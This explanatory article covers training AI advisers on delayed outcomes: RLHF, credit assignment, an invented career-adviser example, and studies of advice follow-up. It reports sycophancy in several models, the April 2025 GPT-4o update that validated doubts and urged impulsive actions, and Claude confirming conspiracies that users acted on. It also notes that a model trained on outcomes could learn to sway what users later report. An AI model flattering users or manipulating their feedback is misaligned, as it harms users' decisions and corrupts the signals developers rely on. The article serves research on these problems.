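# Training AI advisers on outcomes that appear weeks or months later

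## Advice, outcomes and the credit assignment problem

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people bring them personal questions as well as homework and code. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 6% of these, or about 38,000, the user wanted to know what they themselves should do. Health made up 27% of that group and careers 26%, while relationships and money made up noticeably smaller shares.

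It often becomes clear whether such advice was good only after weeks or months, once the user has made a decision and seen the results. Models are usually trained on people's judgements of responses, collected before anyone has acted on the advice. To train on outcomes instead, a developer would have to find out what happened to users afterwards, estimate how much the advice contributed, and use that estimate to update the model. Much of the difficulty is in credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions, here pieces of advice, deserve credit or blame for a later result.

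### An invented career adviser

A small example helps to keep the pieces apart. The adviser in it is fictitious, and so are its users and all the numbers.

A user with a steady job and an offer from a smaller firm asks an AI assistant whether to leave. The assistant can answer in two styles. In style A, it reassures the user that they have clearly thought about this and that it is natural to feel nervous before a change. In style B, it asks how many months the user's savings would last and what the new contract says about notice and probation. When the conversation ends, 80% of users who got style A approve of the response, compared with 70% for style B. Eight weeks later, users are asked in a follow-up message whether they are content with their decision to stay or leave.

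| | Style A (reassures) | Style B (asks about savings and contract) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at the end of the conversation | 80% | 70% |
| Content with the decision after eight weeks | 50% | 56% |

We assume for now that the two groups of users were alike at the start and that everyone answered the follow-up. Style A is pleasant and a bit uninformative, and people like it. It is less extreme than Anthropic's example of excessive agreement, in which a model tells someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

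### Learning from preferences

The standard way to make a model helpful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. The recipe starts with a model that can only continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", such a model may produce the right name followed by a jumble of dates and website text. Developers first train it on example questions with good answers, until it reliably answers what people ask.

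Next come the preferences. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. Nobody could judge every response the model will ever write, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the judges. It takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Its training rests on an old formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

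P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a judge picks. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that judges picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the last step, the main model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the main model's weights makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and pushing its score too high can make responses worse.

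The judge can also be a model. When Anthropic worked on Claude's relationship advice, it had Claude write two responses to each of a set of made-up scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Whether the judge is a person or a model, it grades the text without any information about what the advice led to.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position* that preference training works well where a reader can recognise success at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. With the career question, the reader can't immediately tell whether the advice is good. If the judges share the taste of the users in the example, reassuring responses win more comparisons than they lose, so the reward model scores reassurance higher and the assistant reassures more people, including those whose savings would last only three weeks.

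### Reward, policy, return and advantage

RLHF takes its terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for how well they went, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored higher.

The policy, π(a|x), is the model's rule for choosing a response. It gives the probability of response a in situation x. In this example, x is the user's question about the smaller firm, and a is a response in style A or style B. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each style.

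The reward is the number returned as feedback. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the average reward is 0.80 for style A and 0.70 for style B.

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment until the end of the episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A chess program makes dozens of moves before the game ends, so its return can differ a great deal from its next reward. In standard RLHF, the return equals the reward because, as Lambert explains, an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward, and the response has no effect on which prompt comes next.

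The advantage of a response is how much better its expected return is than the average over the responses the policy might have given. With Q(x,a) for the expected return after response a, and V(x) for the average:

Adv(x,a) = Q(x,a) − V(x), where V(x) = Σ π(a|x) Q(x,a)

If approval is the reward, V is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75, so style A's advantage is +0.05 and style B's is −0.05. Updates raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage, so the assistant moves towards style A. If the reward is instead contentment after eight weeks, V is 0.53, style A's advantage is −0.03 and style B's is +0.03. The same algorithm with the same users then moves the assistant towards style B.

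Training can also turn a small gap in reward into a large gap in how often each style is used. Suppose the developer maximises the average reward minus β times the penalty for drift. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best policy then multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At β = 0.1, the ten-point lead in approval raises style A's share of responses from 50% to 73%, and at β = 0.02 it raises it to 99%. With contentment as the reward, style B's share would instead rise to 65% and 95%.

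The Decoder reports a similar argument by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They would keep human feedback only where it reflects the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tastes or how someone feels after a workout. The outcome of a career move takes longer to appear, however, and many other things that could affect it happen in the meantime.

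### Minsky's question

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In 1961 Minsky pointed out that the result of a chess or checkers game is clear at the end, yet "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem is how to divide the credit among those decisions. Minsky considered a task with a million decisions, each given a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that the machines for which it works are weak problem solvers. He preferred to reward the machine for reaching partial goals along the way.

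Later researchers have phrased the question in many ways, but Pignatelli and colleagues find that they agree on its core, which is how much an action influenced a later result. They add that outside games, feedback tends to come late and carry little information about its causes, which makes it hard to tell luck from good decisions.

Luck strongly affects the career adviser's outcomes. When one style A user and one style B user are picked at random, exactly one of them is content after eight weeks in half of such pairs. In 44% of those pairs, the content user is the one who got style A, even though style B does better on average. A single report is therefore very weak evidence about the advice.

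The forum post *The Credit Assignment Problem* adds that feedback arrives only for the action someone actually took. In one of its examples, a company earned 100,000 in a quarter and must decide whether to reward or punish its chief executive. The sensible choice depends on what the company would have earned under other decisions, which nobody observes. Similarly, a user who got style A never finds out how things would have gone with style B.

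### From the conversation to the report

The path of one piece of advice looks like this:

conversation → decision → action → other events → outcome → report

One user who got style B talks to the assistant in week 0. Over the next few days they check their savings, talk to their partner and decide to take the offer. They resign in week 1 and start at the new firm in week 5. In week 6 the firm loses its largest client, which no adviser could have foreseen. In week 8 the user gets a message asking whether they are content. The assistant's records contain only the conversation and the reply, if there is one. Four things make it hard to link the advice to the outcome: delay, unknown adherence, other causes and missing reports.

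The most obvious difficulty is delay. Users show approval within seconds, but it takes eight weeks to learn whether they are content with the outcome, and by then the company may well have replaced the model that gave the advice. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the wait grows, and that training then tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, which in this case is approval. According to *RLHS* (2025), a paper on showing evaluators simulated outcomes, the known training schemes for consultancy chatbots use the user's immediate satisfaction and leave out whether the decision later suited them.

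Adherence means whether the user did what the assistant advised. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing health, careers or relationships with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The later outcomes of the other quarter probably owe little to what the model recommended. For style B, it is unclear what following the advice would mean, because a user who checks their savings and stays in the old job has arguably followed it as well as one who checks them and leaves.

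Other causes of the outcome include the lost client and other advisers. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom the user would have asked instead.

Missing reports can distort comparisons as well as shrink the sample. Suppose half of style A's discontented users ignore the follow-up and everyone else answers it. Among those who reply, 67% of style A's users are content, against 56% of style B's, so style A wrongly ranks above style B. Most platforms don't yet face this problem because, according to Anderson and colleagues, they rarely observe whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with the problem. Anthropic proposes interviewing people some time after they have received guidance.

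### Tasks that an agent carries out itself

Developers already train AI agents on results that come at the end of long tasks. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by editing files and running programs until it fixes a bug. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for assigning credit across those steps. A typical RLHF response is about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, while the agents in one software engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Often the only reward comes at the end, for success or failure. If the task fails and training spreads that reward evenly over every step, a wrong command at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it.

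This is a hard form of Minsky's problem, but the agent's developers have several advantages over the career adviser's developers. The agent took the steps itself, so they know the steps were carried out. The system receives the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, without anyone having to report it. Sometimes the developers can also restore the task to its state before a particular step, try a different step and compare the two results. Zhang shows that if both versions start from the same state and continue under the same rules, the average difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of what the step contributed.

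Nobody can return a user to week 0 with the old job intact. Zhang also constructs a case without such restoration, in which the text, the action and the result are all recorded, but the record is equally consistent with the action helping on average and with it doing harm. A log of career conversations and follow-up replies can easily have the same ambiguity.

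## When a rating at the end of the conversation is not enough

Following up with users takes weeks and costs money, and for many questions it would add nothing. Someone who asks why their program crashes can run the corrected version and rate the answer a minute later. Developers therefore need a way to tell which kinds of advice call for outcome data. Four questions help:

1. Can the person who rates the answer check it now?
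2. If not, how long does it take for the result to show?
3. Can the answer itself change what the rater expects to happen?
4. How costly is a mistake?

The third question is the least obvious. When people can't check advice, their rating is partly a forecast of how things will go. Forecasts can be far too hopeful without damaging the training, provided they are equally hopeful about every response, because preference training uses only the gaps between scores. In the career example, style A's approval is 30 points above its users' later contentment (80% against 50%), while style B's is 14 points above (70% against 56%). The gap in approval is the gap in outcomes plus the gap in excess hope:

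80 − 70 = (50 − 56) + (30 − 14), or 10 = −6 + 16

If style A had also raised hopes by only 14 points, 64% of its users would have approved, and style B would have ranked first in the ratings.

| Request | Can the rater check now? | Delay | Can the answer change the forecast? | Cost of a mistake | What to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fix | Yes, by running it | Minutes | Hardly | Usually low | Test result or immediate rating |
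| Recipe | No | Hours | A little | Low, apart from allergies and food poisoning | Rating after the meal |
| Medical question | An expert often can, the patient usually can't | Days to years | Yes | High | Expert ratings and some outcomes |
| Career choice | No | Weeks to months | Yes | High and hard to undo | Outcomes |

The questions are best asked in order. If the rater can check the answer, an immediate rating is enough. If not, but the result arrives within hours, the developer can wait for it before asking for a rating. If the delay is long and the answer can sway the rater's forecast of the result, an immediate rating may rank responses wrongly. Whether a follow-up is worth the expense then depends on how serious a mistake would be.

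A rating at the end of the conversation is enough for some medical questions but not others. A pharmacist can check immediately whether a painkiller is safe to take with someone's blood pressure tablets, so there is no reason to wait and see who falls ill. But the pharmacist can't tell from the answer whether a worried reader will see a doctor. Outcome data is more valuable when the stakes are high, but it would then be wrong to give people bad answers to see what happens.

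### How agreement changes the forecast

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 leading models. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

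Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect the reader. In the last one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those who got endorsement felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated the responses higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

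So the same answer changed how people saw their situation and led them to rate the answer higher. Users can hardly correct for this, because the answer has shifted the judgement they would use to correct it. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In the two earlier experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma, how right they felt did not depend significantly on whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, or on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A developer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by making the assistant sound less friendly.

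Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow up to see who apologised or which friendships survived. No crowd had voted on the private conflicts in the last experiment, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. They provide strong evidence that agreement changes both the forecast and the rating, but less evidence about how much worse people's lives become.

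### Approval before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, with a tool that gives researchers statistics and summaries instead of individual chats. They studied three risks: that the user ends up with false beliefs, leaves moral judgements to the AI, or leaves personal decisions and actions to it. A small Claude model first removed conversations where these risks hardly arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest on each risk, from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's.

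Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time of the study, illustrates the risks with someone thinking of quitting their job. Claude might give them wrong ideas about which other roles would suit them. They might start to put job titles and pay ahead of the creative work they actually care about. Or they might send a Claude-written cover letter that leaves out their real motives.

The researchers call these risks disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does next. But in some conversations, users wrote that they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. The researchers counted these separately, as actual disempowerment. To study user approval, they applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

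| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Judgements handed over | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions handed over | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

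The first two columns describe the December sample, and the last two describe the rated conversations. Severe cases are rare, but they are concentrated in the topics one would expect from the four questions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% in software development. The rate was also under 1% for education and career, which Anthropic counts as a single topic, so the career adviser's users probably face little risk of severe cases.

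Users approved of conversations in which they handed over a judgement or an action, but this reversed when there were signs that they had gone through with it. People who had sent messages worded by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". This would be expected if people base immediate ratings on how they think things will turn out and later ratings on experience.

Some of the reversal, however, follows from how the researchers defined the category. The grading model identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to click thumbs up. The researchers also compared different conversations rather than asking the same users twice, and the data include only people who chose to press a button.

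False beliefs are the exception, because users who had adopted one and apparently acted on it still rated their conversations above average, and most went on believing it. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages over conspiracies that Claude had confirmed. Training on later reports could have the same problem. Suppose the career adviser falsely convinces a user that their firm is about to go bankrupt, and the user leaves. Eight weeks later, the user may well be content and relieved to have got out in time, so the follow-up would be recorded as a success.

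Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours such answers, as users do. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement, and the team kept the 360 most likely to do so. Another Claude model wrote 32 responses to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best from samples of increasing size. If the reward model favoured responses that take over the user's judgement, their share among those chosen would rise with sample size. The share stayed roughly level, so choosing with this reward model neither made such responses much more common nor eliminated them.

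In one of the paper's examples, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to decide what they should do. One response tells them to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first but leaves the decision to the user. The reward model gave the first 0.838 and the second −0.139. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the first response a 73% chance of being preferred. This preference is hard to call a mistake, because the user asked for a decision, little was at stake, and they would know by the evening whether it had worked.

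### Pleasant conversations and lonelier weeks

Trials that measure people again weeks later avoid some of these problems. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the group with daily conversations also rated the conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did.

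A company that looked only at how much people enjoyed their conversations would have counted the month as an improvement. The harm to each person may have been small, since a trial this large can detect slight changes. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected to detect differences of 0.06 standard deviations even if a fifth of the planned 10,000 participants dropped out. The researchers never saw what anyone discussed. The trial compares more AI conversation with less, so it can't show which style of answer a developer should reward.

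UBC News reports a similar split between mood and loneliness in a smaller experiment with first-year students in Canada (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Students who texted with a chatbot were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote a one-sentence journal entry. After two weeks, only the students who had texted with another student were less lonely.

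Useful answers can have a similar side effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Most of them used AI mainly to get things done. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, and the difference was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the assistant. A code fix can pass every test and still replace a chat with a colleague, and we won't detect this kind of harm with the four questions because they are asked about one answer at a time.

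### What happened when OpenAI trained on thumbs

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an example of what training on immediate approval can do. An update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism reports in *Flattening Flattery* that OpenAI concluded this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's view that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

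A made-up calculation for the career adviser shows how a new signal can outweigh an old one without anyone touching the old one. Suppose the existing reward model scores style B 0.05 higher than style A, and thumbs score style A 0.10 higher than style B. If the developer gives thumbs a weight of w and the old signal a weight of 1 − w, style A's lead is

0.10w − 0.05(1 − w) = 0.15w − 0.05

Once thumbs make up more than a third of the total, the combined reward favours style A.

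OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but users liked it in A/B tests, which show different versions to different people, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI later admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

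Testers sensed this failure before the release and users complained within days, so noticing it didn't require eight weeks of follow-up. The episode is good evidence against giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too much weight, but weaker evidence for using outcome data, since listening to the testers would have been enough. A subtler bias, like the career adviser's preference for reassurance, might not have produced any complaints.

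### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Companies would keep using immediate preferences for summaries, coding, searching and similar work. In the new mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would have to give brief reasons when it disagrees, and the user could always overrule it.

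Anderson and colleagues' main example is someone who repeatedly asks about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the situation. No rating of a single answer will penalise that effect. The researchers suggest three kinds of training signal that could penalise it, at very different costs.

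The signals that are easiest to measure are features of a single response that psychologists link to well-being. A grader can check whether the response helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider the other person's view, and offers support without endorsing everything they say. For the career adviser, asking about savings could be one such feature. Researchers would still have to establish that these features lead to better outcomes, because otherwise the developer would only be training on psychologists' preferences instead of users'.

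A more expensive option is to train a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Its predictions can provide a reward at every turn, long before the outcome is known. But the developer first needs past conversations with known outcomes to train it on, and must decide which outcomes count as good.

Direct comparison requires the most resources. The developer waits, finds out which conversations led to less regret or greater clarity, and trains the model to prefer those. The developer doesn't need to work out which turn caused the result. But single comparisons are very noisy, as the invented adviser's numbers showed.

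Anderson and colleagues want truthfulness, support and the user's freedom to decide to remain separate targets, whichever of these signals is added. They also want explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

### The case for immediate preferences as the default

The best argument for the current default is that immediate ratings are plentiful and express the user's own judgment. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the career adviser's developer needs about 290 ratings for each style to tell 80% approval from 70%. Telling 56% contentment from 50% takes about 1,080 follow-up replies for each style. If one user in ten answers the follow-up, each test of a change would require about 10,800 conversations per style and an eight-week wait.

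The choice of outcome is also a value judgement. Someone who leaves a safe job may be miserable after eight weeks and glad after two years. Others might accept the misery for the sake of work they believe in. A developer who trains on contentment in week 8 has decided for them that the purpose of the move was to be content by then. Sharma and colleagues allow that users' approval of handing over decisions could reflect a lasting wish to defer, which would make the ratings less mistaken than they seem.

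Developers can also improve immediate judgements by using expert raters, giving model judges better written principles, or showing raters a simulated outcome before they decide. Training on real outcomes has its own dangers, since a model can learn to influence what users later report.

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that the assistant would become intrusive and moralising, and they reply that the ordinary mode would stay as it is. The second is that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy problems. They concede this, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. The third is paternalism. They respond that users would have a choice, openness about the training and the right to switch back, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. The fourth is that better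 product design would be enough. They think design features would have to keep counteracting a model trained to win approval, and might erode over time.

The reply on paternalism is fairly convincing, but making the mode optional has a drawback. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, users mostly sought validation or instructions. Such users seem unlikely to choose a mode that challenges them, so much of the harm would remain in the default mode. The reply on measurement is less persuasive, because contentment after eight weeks may be a poor target too, even if it is not engagement.

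Anderson and colleagues also suggest starting cautiously, by using voluntary follow-ups for evaluation first and training on them only once they have proved valid. The career adviser's developer could keep training on immediate ratings and send the week-8 question to a sample of users. If the two styles rank in the same order on both measures, the immediate rating is probably good enough for this kind of question. If the order differs, as in the example, the developer has to find out whether the advice or something else made the difference, which depends first on how the follow-up question is worded and who answers it.

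## Asking users later what happened

By week 8, the career adviser's users may have forgotten what they hoped for when they asked about the smaller firm, and some will have changed their idea of what a good job is. A useful follow-up therefore begins in week 0, when the assistant records what the user wants and expects. The developer then decides which outcome to measure and when. In week 8, the developer asks what the user did, and then how it turned out.

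*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) used roughly this design. Levitt, an economist, ran a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could let a virtual coin decide. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them on the question "Should I quit my job". Users first rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change they were considering. Two and six months later, Levitt asked whether they had made it, how happy they were and whether they would choose the same again.

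### Recording the goal and the forecast

One user wants to join a smaller firm for more interesting work, and another wants to join it for a shorter commute. If the assistant doesn't ask about their reasons, the developer has to guess what counts as success for each of them. The assistant only needs to ask one question before giving advice: "What would have to be true in a few months for you to be glad you made this decision?"

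The forecast can be a percentage, and is worth collecting both before and after the advice. A user might put the chance of being content in eight weeks at 60%, and a reassuring reply might raise that to 85%. In week 8, the developer can check whether users whose forecasts rose this way had good reason to become more hopeful.

Users' forecasts of their own choices also help developers interpret slow decisions. After two months, Levitt's participants had made changes less often than they had predicted, but by six months the gap had closed. Without the forecasts, a developer might mistake someone who is slow to resign for someone who has decided to stay.

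### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | In the example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction question | "How content are you with your decision?" | The user's overall view, on their own terms | How much of it is due to luck or today's mood |
| Regret question | "Would you make the same decision again?" | A comparison with the other option | The user never tried the other option and has to imagine it |
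| Goal-specific fact | "Are you still in the job?" | Something most people can report accurately | Whether the fact is good or bad for this user |
| Validated well-being scale | Questions on mood or life satisfaction that researchers have tested for reliability | Changes the user doesn't connect with the advice | Small effects, because the rest of life also moves the score |
| Passively recorded data | Whether the user comes back to the assistant | People who ignore surveys | Why they came back or stayed away |

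Two of these measures diverged in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the researchers asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. People who said they had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. But the difference was just as large in the control group, who had only chatted with the model about their hobbies. On a score that combined ten questionnaires on health and well-being, people who had received personal advice were no better off than the hobby group. A developer who asked only the first question, and only of people who had received personal advice, would have seen a benefit that was probably not specific to that advice.

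Scales can also reveal harm that an average hides. The trial included a short screening test for depression and another for anxiety, each with a score above which a person may need clinical attention. Roughly 6–8% of participants in each condition got markedly worse on these tests. The rate was about the same among people who had received advice and people who had talked about hobbies, but it would look alarming in a follow-up of advice users alone.

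For studies of long-term well-being, Anderson and colleagues suggest combining established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with outcomes specific to the decision. The specific outcomes are probably more useful for the career adviser, since one conversation about a job will rarely change someone's life satisfaction much.

A fact such as "still in the job" should be interpreted in light of the user's goal. Suppose style B led a user to read the probation clause, which they then used to leave a terrible employer after two weeks. They are no longer in the job, but the advice served them well. The developer could first ask whether the user is still in the job, then whether they got what they wanted in week 0, and then whether they would make the same decision again.

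### Choosing the date

The drawbacks of a change often appear before its benefits. In week 2, the user who takes the job offer is working out their notice, may have had an awkward talk with their boss, and has not started the new job. A user who stays has none of these problems.

To see how this affects the ranking of the two styles, suppose that 60% of style A's users and 30% of style B's leave their old job, and that users' contentment depends only on whether they left and when the developer asks.

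| Share who are content | Week 2 | Week 8 | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who left | 35% | 42% | 70% |
| People who stayed | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| All style A users | 46% | 50% | 67% |
| All style B users | 54% | 56% | 64% |

Style A looks worse than style B in week 2 and in week 8 (using the same week-8 figures as before), but it is ahead after six months. The developer would train the assistant towards style B if it used the eight-week replies and towards style A if it used the six-month replies.

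Levitt's results resemble this pattern. People whose coin flip came up in favor of an important change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, were happier six months later than those whose flip came up in favor of carrying on as before. In an article on the PBS website, Maas quotes Levitt's summary that people who changed something were "no worse off after two months and much better off six months later". The participants were undecided people who had chosen to flip a coin on a website, so the result is weak evidence about users who have good reasons to stay.

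Waiting longer to ask is also a problem because people adapt to many events, usually faster than they expect. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) asked 40 students how happy they would be at the end of the semester with and without an important purchase they were considering. The students expected a large difference. About two months later, the 11 who had bought the item were no happier than the 29 who hadn't. The groups are small, but people who got good career advice and people who got bad advice could similarly report the same general happiness once they were used to their new situations. Their answers about pay or working hours would still differ.

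Asking after a short delay can mislead because early effects may fade. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had just discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but this difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. However, fewer people may answer later surveys. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six.

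The best date to ask users what happened depends on the decision. By then, most users should have had time to act and experience the result, which for a new job might mean waiting until the end of the probation period. If the developer can ask twice, the second set of answers shows whether the ranking from the first lasts.

### Asking what the user did

Answers to the question "Did you follow the advice?" are hard to interpret. When Luettgau and colleagues asked it, 65% of people who had discussed careers said yes, as did 73% of those who had discussed health and about 60% of the hobby group, who hadn't come for advice. These are self-reports, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

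Users can follow style B whether they leave or stay, so it is better to ask them separately whether they worked out how long their savings would last, read the notice period in the contract, and accepted the offer. The developer can then tell a user who checked everything and stayed from one who never opened the contract.

Developers should keep the replies of people who ignored the advice, and store what each user reported doing alongside the result, because people who follow advice differ from people who don't. In the trial, those who reported following the advice improved more in well-being, and this was also true in the hobby group. They may have been more motivated to change something in their lives. Developers therefore still need a comparison group to estimate what the advice caused.

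### Errors of memory and judgement

Even honest users make systematic mistakes when they look back. One is outcome bias, judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students knew these odds. They rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

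The original study was small, and each student read both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people who each read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said one should not take the outcome into account, those who read about a success gave higher ratings than those who read about a failure.

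A user whose new firm loses its largest client in week 6 will probably think less of the advice. This does less damage over many users. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are fair evidence about a series of similar decisions, because they show how likely each result is. Some firms lose clients after advice in style A and some after advice in style B, and with enough reports the bad luck roughly evens out. If the developer needs a verdict on a single response, an expert who doesn't know the outcome is a better judge than the user.

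Hindsight bias distorts people's memory of what they expected. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Some time after each trip, the students were unexpectedly asked to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher chances than they had. This was true of 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the two figures come largely from different classes. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

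The evidence on hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. In that experiment, people who knew a result judged how likely it would have seemed if they hadn't known it. The Nixon study is closer to a follow-up because it compared people's memories with their own written forecasts.

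People's memories of how they expected to feel can also shift. Shortly before the 2008 US presidential election, Meyvis and colleagues asked supporters of John McCain how happy they would be with the result a week after an Obama victory. Their average prediction was 1.89 on a nine-point scale. A week after the election, their happiness averaged 2.73, and they remembered having predicted 2.44. In another experiment, students recalled how happy they had expected to be if Obama became the Democratic candidate. Those who listened to a cheerful piece by Mozart remembered expecting more happiness than those who listened to a sombre one by Mahler. The career adviser's users may remember their hopes for the new job differently on a good day than on a bad one.

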